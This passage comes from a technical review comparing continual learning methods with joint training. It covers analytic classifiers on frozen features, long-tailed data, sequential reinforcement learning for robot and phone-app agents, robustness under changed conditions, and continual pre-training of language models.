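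(The paper's main text gives a rule for choosing the signs that omits a "− 1" found in its proof. In this example, the rule as printed would lower both entries and move both means to (1, 1). Anyone implementing AnaCP should use the version in the proof.)

The experiments used ten phases and two pre-trained transformers, DINOv2 and the weaker MoCo v3. The joint linear probe is a linear head trained by gradient descent on frozen features of all the data. These are final accuracies, with the gap to joint fine-tuning in brackets:

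| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Birds | TinyImageNet | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DINOv2** | | | | | |
| KLDA | 88.64 (4.7) | 77.75 (11.0) | 89.54 (0.3) | 82.91 (5.9) | 86.40 (3.5) |
| Joint linear probe | 89.29 (4.1) | 82.49 (6.3) | 89.33 (0.5) | 85.43 (3.4) | 86.84 (3.1) |
| AnaCP | 92.15 (1.2) | 86.60 (2.2) | 90.57 (−0.7) | 87.35 (1.5) | 90.65 (−0.7) |
| Joint fine-tuning | 93.35 | 88.79 | 89.87 | 88.81 | 89.92 |
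| **MoCo v3** | | | | | |
| KLDA | 81.15 (6.3) | 56.92 (16.6) | 71.39 (7.9) | 75.67 (6.9) | 69.11 (12.9) |
| Joint linear probe | 83.81 (3.6) | 59.16 (14.4) | 63.19 (16.1) | 81.12 (1.4) | 41.95 (40.0) |
| AnaCP | 83.70 (3.8) | 67.30 (6.2) | 78.61 (0.6) | 79.32 (3.2) | 78.70 (3.3) |
| Joint fine-tuning | 87.45 | 73.54 | 79.24 | 82.54 | 81.98 |

With DINOv2, AnaCP was within 2.2 points of joint fine-tuning on every dataset and beat it on two. With MoCo v3, it scored below joint fine-tuning on all five, by up to 6.2 points. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but see no reason to choose the weaker model when both have the same architecture.

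Much of AnaCP's lead over KLDA comes from fine-tuning on the first phase and from using ridge regression instead of KLDA, rather than from the new projection. In the ablation with DINOv2, a ridge classifier without steps 3 to 5 reached 91.1% on CIFAR-100 and 85.1% on ImageNet-R. The full method added 0.7 to 1.5 points on the five datasets.

Like the drift corrections, AnaCP's projection can't restore information that the backbone has discarded.

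### Dependence on the first phase

Fine-tuning on the first phase makes the number of phases matter again, because more phases usually means fewer classes in the first one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration*, measured the effect with a vision transformer and a ridge classifier. They either froze the transformer from the start or first trained small added modules on phase 1, using adapters (small extra layers) or LoRA:

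| | CIFAR-100, 10 phases | CIFAR-100, 20 phases | ImageNet-R, 10 phases | ImageNet-R, 20 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen from the start | 84.61 | 84.64 | 70.12 | 69.95 |
| Adapters trained on phase 1 | 90.80 | 89.39 | 77.78 | 76.17 |
| LoRA trained on phase 1 | 90.62 | 3.36 | 78.90 | 77.27 |

The number of phases did not affect the fully frozen network, as the derivation predicts. Adapters gained 6 to 8 points with ten phases and about 1.5 points less with 20. LoRA did about as well except in one case, where accuracy collapsed to 3.36%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LoRA had specialized too narrowly or had learned the first phase poorly. The first phase had only five classes in that experiment and at least ten in the other three. The collapse is a good reason to check the adapted features before freezing them, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

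Frozen features may be unable to express what a later phase needs, a problem the VILA paper calls representation rigidity. If y holds the correct outputs for a later phase and P projects onto what the frozen features can express, the error is at least ‖(I − P)y‖². Suppose the correct outputs for two cats and two dogs are (1, 1, −1, −1), but the only surviving feature is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The two lists have a dot product of zero, so Py is zero and a linear classifier can't reduce the error at all, even with more data or a better update rule. VILA adds features from CLIP, a frozen model pre-trained on images with text, to cover more of what later phases might need.

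### Rare classes

Standard benchmarks have similar numbers of images per class, which suits analytic classifiers. In *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested these classifiers on data where a few classes are common and most are rare. On a version of CIFAR-100 with this imbalance, using DINOv2, KLDA reached 49.3% and AnaCP 72.9%, while the nearest class mean reached 80.4%.

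Tran and colleagues blame the matrix inverse. In a direction where G has size g, the inverse multiplies by 1/(g + λ). If g is 10,000 for a direction that common classes use and 1 for a direction that only rare classes use, then with λ = 1 the inverse gives the rare direction, including its noise, about 5,000 times as much weight as the common one. Raising λ to 10,000 reduces the noise but halves the weight of the common direction. Tran and colleagues instead add artificial features to the totals for rare classes, which they make by blending pairs of real features and rescaling the result to length 1. This raised AnaCP's accuracy to 82.7%.

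Class frequency probably also matters in a simpler way. Each column of H is the class mean multiplied by the number of images, so a class with five images gets a column about a hundredth the size of one with 500. A plain ridge classifier scored 95.4% on the most frequent classes and 12.5% on the rarest. AIR, which weights classes by the inverse of their frequency, scored 64.9% overall, compared with 48.8% for the plain classifier. The blending remedy raised the plain classifier to 65.5%, but with MoCo v3, the plain classifier with blending scored 52.4% and AIR scored 65.1%.

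These failures aren't forgetting, because fitting the same ridge classifier jointly would give the same weights and the same poor accuracy on rare classes. The tests include no jointly fine-tuned network, so they don't measure the joint-training gap on such data.

### Data unlike the pre-training set

The joint linear probe is trained on all the data at once, so it helps show how much of the gap comes from the frozen features. With DINOv2, it fell 0.5 points short of joint fine-tuning on birds but 6.3 short on ImageNet-R. With MoCo v3, which was pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, it fell 1.4 points short on TinyImageNet, whose photographs come from ImageNet, and 14.4 short on ImageNet-R. We would expect this pattern if frozen features work best on data like the pre-training data.

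The probe scored 42.0% on cars with MoCo v3, but LDA, also a linear classifier, reached 69.7% on the same features. The probe must have been badly trained, so much of its 40-point gap is not evidence of poor features.

Evidence from more distant data is limited. Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025), in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, knew of no continual learning study in which the data change drastically between phases, so they tested frozen features on an extreme case. They generated images of random noise and labelled each one by whether a fixed weighted sum of its pixels was positive or negative. A small network trained on the pixels reached about 80% accuracy. Classifiers trained on frozen features from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet couldn't learn the task, even with all the data available at once. The experiment shows that a backbone can discard the information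 a later task requires, but not how often this happens with real data such as medical scans or satellite images.

### Whether features must be learned continually

Momeni and Liu argue that a continual learner usually doesn't need to learn new features. Their reasons are that changing the features without access to the old data causes forgetting that a small replay buffer can't fully repair, and that features learned separately for each phase are hard to compare. They also compare the learner to a human adult, who can learn to recognize a new breed of dog from familiar features such as fur texture and ear shape. The AnaCP paper concludes that forgetting in the representation is not the main limitation when the pre-trained model is strong.

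The first two reasons show that learning features continually is difficult, but whether it is necessary depends on what the backbone has already learned, and the results vary widely across datasets. Frozen features came within about a point of joint fine-tuning on the text and bird datasets, but fell further short on ImageNet-R, even with DINOv2.

Freezing also relies on joint training done beforehand. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images collected in advance, so it could learn features that are useful across many kinds of picture. Bayle and colleagues object that using such a backbone assumes future classes will differ in ways that mattered during pre-training. The comparison remains fair when the joint reference starts from the same backbone, but a small gap then shows that the later phases required few new features, not that a network could have learned the backbone's features in phases.

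Momeni and Liu accept that some domains will need better features, and they recommend fine-tuning the backbone on a large unlabeled dataset from the domain before continual learning begins. This works if the need is known beforehand. If it becomes clear only after several phases, updating the backbone puts G and H out of date and brings back drift and forgetting.

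## Continuing to train large pre-trained models

Developers can also keep updating a large pre-trained model's weights as new data arrive. In several recent experiments, the accuracy of such models ended within a few points of joint training, sometimes with no protection against forgetting. However, the models were usually given the task's identity, and most of the test conditions were similar to the training conditions.

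### Robot models

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models in simulation, one task at a time, with no access to earlier tasks. Their main model, OpenVLA-OFT, has 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on a few demonstrations, so that it sometimes succeeded at every task. They then trained it on five tasks in turn, with 5,120 or 10,240 attempts at each, updating only small LoRA matrices.

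The training method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts, each scoring 1 for success or 0 for failure. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, they each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

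The joint reference practised all the tasks at once. These are success rates in per cent. The last two rows use other robot models and four tasks instead of five:

| | Before | Sequential | Joint | Gap | Share of joint training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a bowl from different places | 56.9 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 4.6 | 84% |
| Putting different objects in a basket | 55.6 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 2.5 | 94% |
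| Longer tasks | 83.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 0.7 | 91% |
| Kitchen tasks | 18.9 | 29.5 | 31.4 | 1.9 | 85% |
| Putting different objects on a plate | 51.6 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 1.9 | 91% |

The 0.7-point gap on the longer tasks is larger than it looks, because joint training itself added only 7.5 points there. Hu and colleagues report a gap below 5 points in all their robustness checks, but the gap was 5.6 and 6.0 points in two of the three other task orders they tried for the bowl tasks.

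Hardly any of the gap on the bowl tasks comes from forgetting. Success on the first four tasks fell by an average of 0.3 points after the model had learned them. Average success on all five tasks, each measured right after the model trained on it, was therefore about 81.4%, already 4.4 points below joint training. With the weight penalty EWC, final success was 66.1%, because there was little forgetting to prevent and the penalty made new tasks harder to learn.

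Hu and colleagues took the three settings with the largest gaps and doubled the number of attempts on the weakest task in each. The sequential model then matched the joint one. With five equally long phases, however, this adds 20% to the sequential model's total training, all of it on the task with the most room to improve, while the joint model's training stayed the same. The result shows that sequential training had not reached its limit below the joint model's level, but not that it matches joint training given the same amount of training. Hu and colleagues suggest that joint training may learn more from each attempt because the tasks help one another, which is close to what Hess and colleagues call co-observation. A fair comparison would give the joint model the same extra attempts.

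### Agents that operate apps

In *CGL*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look at a phone's screen and choose where to tap or what to type. They divided 89 Android apps into seven groups, such as shopping, travel and education, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one group after another. Every method began with supervised training on the first group.

Their method, also called CGL, combines reinforcement learning with supervised training. When none of the model's attempts earns the full reward, the model learns from a correct demonstration instead. The demonstrations count more when the model is uncertain about its actions. If the supervised gradient points partly against the reinforcement learning gradient, CGL removes the opposing part. For example, if the reinforcement learning gradient is (1, 0), CGL changes a supervised gradient of (−0.5, 1) to (0, 1).

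Yao and colleagues trained two joint references, which got 82.41% of steps right with reinforcement learning and 83.48% with supervised training. (The table that compares them labels these figures as accuracy on whole tasks, but they match the step accuracies elsewhere in the paper.) The results after all seven groups were:

| | Steps correct | Forgetting | Gap to joint reinforcement learning | Gap to joint supervised training |
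|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.90 | 5.73 | 5.51 | 6.58 |
| Supervised, 5% replay | 79.80 | 3.11 | 2.61 | 3.68 |
| Supervised, penalty on changed outputs | 80.84 | 1.01 | 1.57 | 2.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.95 |
| CGL | 82.33 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.15 |

CGL therefore almost matched joint reinforcement learning and fell about a point short of joint supervised training. In a second task order it scored 82.61%, slightly above joint reinforcement learning. Joint supervised training is the better comparison because CGL also uses demonstrations. A joint model trained with CGL's own mixture would be an even better comparison.

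Measuring accuracy by step also makes the gap look small, because one wrong step can spoil a whole task. Step accuracy was 82.33% for CGL and 83.48% for joint supervised training, a gap of 1.15 points, but the shares of tasks completed without an error were 38.03% and 41.66%, a gap of 3.6 points. If every task had five steps with independent errors, those step accuracies would give similar shares, 37.8% and 40.5%.

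### Lost robustness

Both studies mostly tested the models under their training conditions. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a learned task when those conditions change. They trained the robot model Pi0 from demonstrations on four sets of ten tasks, one task at a time. Half of every batch was replayed from earlier tasks, with 1,000 frames stored per task.

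They then tested each task in its original form and with seven kinds of change, including different lighting, camera angles, backgrounds and wording of the instruction. The forgetting score here is the average drop in success over all later phases, in percentage points:

| | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, different places | 2.6 | 40 |
| Different objects | −0.5 | 48 |
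| Different goals | −1.7 | 42 |
| Longer, mixed tasks | −3.6 | 16 |

In the original conditions the model forgot almost nothing, and it improved slightly on three of the four sets. In the changed conditions, success often fell to about zero after one or two more tasks. The drop was smaller on the longer tasks, but nearly all the later scores there were zero, so success can't have been much above 16% to begin with. The smaller drop therefore isn't a sign of better retention.

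Ruiz and colleagues tested whether the features still held useful information by training linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it was handling. A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average position, and negative if they are worse. Probes trained in the original conditions did badly in the changed ones, with a median R² of −1.32 for the object's position when they read the combined image and language features. New probes trained in the changed conditions mostly recovered the lost accuracy, but did not match the original probes in the original conditions. Of these three setups, using the original probe in the changed conditions gave the worst predictions in 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object.

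This resembles the difference between an old classifier head and a new one. The positions can often still be read from the features, but not by a probe fitted to the original conditions. The evidence is weaker than it would be for a classifier. Some of the changes move the objects or the robot, so a probe may fail only because the positions fall outside its training range. The model also receives the robot's joint readings as input, which makes the gripper's position easy to predict. A policy also needs more information than the two positions.

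The study covers one model, one replay method and one random seed. It compares the model only with its own earlier versions, so it doesn't show how robust a jointly trained model would have been. Hu and colleagues' models kept or improved their success on tasks they had never been trained on, but this doesn't test how they handle trained tasks in unfamiliar conditions. A joint-training gap that is small on the original test images or scenes may not stay small elsewhere.

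### Language and vision-language models

Language models are pre-trained on so much text that repeating the training for every update takes a great deal of computation. If the text arrives in ten equal parts, retraining on all the text so far after each one takes 5.5 times as much computation in total as continuing from the previous model.

Pre-training usually ends with a very low learning rate, and a model that continues training at that rate tends to adapt poorly to new text. Raising the rate again helps it adapt but increases forgetting. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, raised the learning rate at the start of the new phase, lowered it again by the end, and replaced some of the new text with old text. This replay added no computation because the total amount of text stayed the same. They used 5%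 old text when moving between two English collections and 25% when moving from English to German.

The updated models with 405 million parameters matched models trained from scratch on both collections, in average loss and in average score on language tests. A 10-billion-parameter model also matched its from-scratch counterpart after the English update. These were mostly single updates with hundreds of billions of tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads), so they don't show what happens after many small updates.

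Similar savings are possible for models that match images with text. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) used image-text pairs dated from 2014 to 2022. Continuing from the last model with replay needed 2.5 times less computation than the standard practice of retraining from scratch. In their survey, Masip and colleagues describe a later benchmark, FoMo-in-Flux, which limits computation but not storage. On this benchmark, replaying data from earlier updates was critical, while replaying the original pre-training data had little effect. Combining replay with averaging the weights of successive models gave the best results.

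Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed long test for language models in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it once for each of the other 113. In the best run overall, half the data in each update came from the new month and half from earlier months, and the peak learning rate declined from one month to the next.

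The alternative was to train seven models from scratch, about one every two years, and always use the latest. The table gives the difference in loss from the last of these, trained on data up to July 2024, so lower is better. A difference of 0.01 means about 1% higher perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The last column is average accuracy on 22 general language tasks:

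| | Tokens used | Earlier months | Current month | Future months | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual, no replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6 |
| Continual, best run | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 | 49.3 |
| Continual, same method | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 | – |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 50.6 |

The best continual run practically matched periodic retraining on earlier months and beat it on current and future ones, while using 2.6 times less computation. It did better on the current month partly because a retrained model could be up to two years out of date.

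Continual training saves compute only if an up-to-date model is needed throughout the period. The July 2024 model trained from scratch used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the best continual run, so someone who needed a single model at the end would have done better to train it from scratch. A continual run on 220 billion tokens used 5.3 times less compute than the whole series of retrained models, but its perplexity on earlier months was almost 3% higher than theirs.

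A gap also remained on the general tasks. The best continual run, which used the same replay but did not lower the peak learning rate, scored 50.1%, compared with 50.6% for the final retrained model. Li and colleagues also trained the May 2013 model on all the other months together. It reached 49.9%, so at least part of the gap may come from the starting weights rather than the order of the later data. The gap's exact size is uncertain because 0.5 points is less than twice the standard deviation between runs (0.3 points).

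The effect of replay varies by subject, which averages over web pages don't show. Replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, an older programming library, but worsened them for PyTorch, a newer one, because many of the replayed pages dated from before PyTorch existed. Forgetting outdated material can be useful, and a single joint-training gap doesn't distinguish useful forgetting from harmful forgetting.

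Replay remains common in this field, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), and recent work has looked for ways to use it with less computation. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a small amount of replay was a better use of computation than a larger model, but a large amount was a worse one. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 1 billion selected tokens beat replay with 10 billion. Because selecting the data also takes computation, processor hours fell by a factor of 3.9 rather than 10. This comparison shows the improvement over replay but doesn't measure the remaining gap to joint training.

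### Why the gaps are smaller

Hu and colleagues tested three possible reasons by removing one part of their method at a time on the bowl tasks. The second column below follows from the final success rate and the forgetting score:

| | Before | Right after each task | At the end | Unpractised tasks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.9 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| Demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 92.9 | 29.9 | 1.1 |
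| Small network (12 million parameters) | 66.8 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| All weights updated, no LoRA | 56.9 | 40.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the large pre-trained model, LoRA and reinforcement learning are all needed to avoid forgetting. But only the second row clearly shows forgetting, where the model learned each task very well from demonstrations and then lost most of what it had learned. In the last two rows, success right after practising a task was already lower than before training. Both networks seem to have lost their initial abilities early on, and an agent that always fails gets no useful signal from GRPO.

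**Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs.** Suppose a robot has three ways to grasp a cup, A, B and C, and chooses them with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. If the demonstrations all use C, supervised training might move the probabilities to 5%, 5% and 90%. Reinforcement learning rarely tries C, so if A works, it might move them to 90%, 9% and 1%. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

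KL = Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old),

which is 3.82 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. Both robots now grasp the cup reliably, but the second has changed much less.

The phone experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from this smaller change and not from reinforcement learning itself. Adding a KL divergence penalty to supervised training closed 85% of the gap in step accuracy between it and reinforcement learning. Plain supervised training also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may account for some of its forgetting. Ruiz and colleagues' robot learned from demonstrations and still forgot almost nothing in the original conditions, so replay can also limit forgetting there.

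**Small updates to the weights.** LoRA restricts each update to a low-rank matrix, but the rank seems to have little effect on forgetting. When Hu and colleagues raised it from 32 to 512, the updates became about as complex as those of full training, yet forgetting was still only 0.6 points. However, the updates were only about a tenth the size of those in full training. Full training collapsed, but it used the same learning rate as LoRA, and a lower rate might have prevented this.

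Small updates can also limit learning. In FoMo-in-Flux, models trained with LoRA retained old abilities well but gained new ones slowly. Hu and colleagues argue that this matters less for reinforcement learning, because an attempt that ends in success or failure provides only about one bit of information. Their LoRA matrices had around 100 million weights to store what the model learned from about 50,000 attempts.

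Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pre-trained networks forgot less than randomly initialized ones, and larger networks forgot less than smaller ones. Results from the small robot network can't separate the effects of pre-training and size, because it also had a different design and had learned from only 30 demonstrations. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each network's updates affected weights that mattered for earlier abilities, and got 0.16 for the small network and 0.02 for the large one. These figures are hard to compare because they scaled each network's figures by its own most important weight.

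For language models, size alone had a modest effect. Without replay, a model with 1 billion parameters had a loss on earlier months 0.079 above the reference, compared with 0.072 for a model with 3 billion. Replay lowered these gaps to 0.028 and 0.024.

**Related tasks.** All five bowl tasks end with the same bowl on the same plate, and phone apps share menus, search boxes and buttons, so practising one task may maintain the skills for another. Neither study varied task similarity alone. The language experiments come closer to this, since Ibrahim and colleagues used five times as much replay for German as for a second English collection.

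The robot's instruction also names the task, so the model avoids the confusion between phases that accounted for much of the gap in image classification. A test without that help would train a large pre-trained image model with the same method on classes that arrive in phases, then require it to choose among all of them. This would be fairer than withholding the robot's instruction, which would leave the robot with no specified task.
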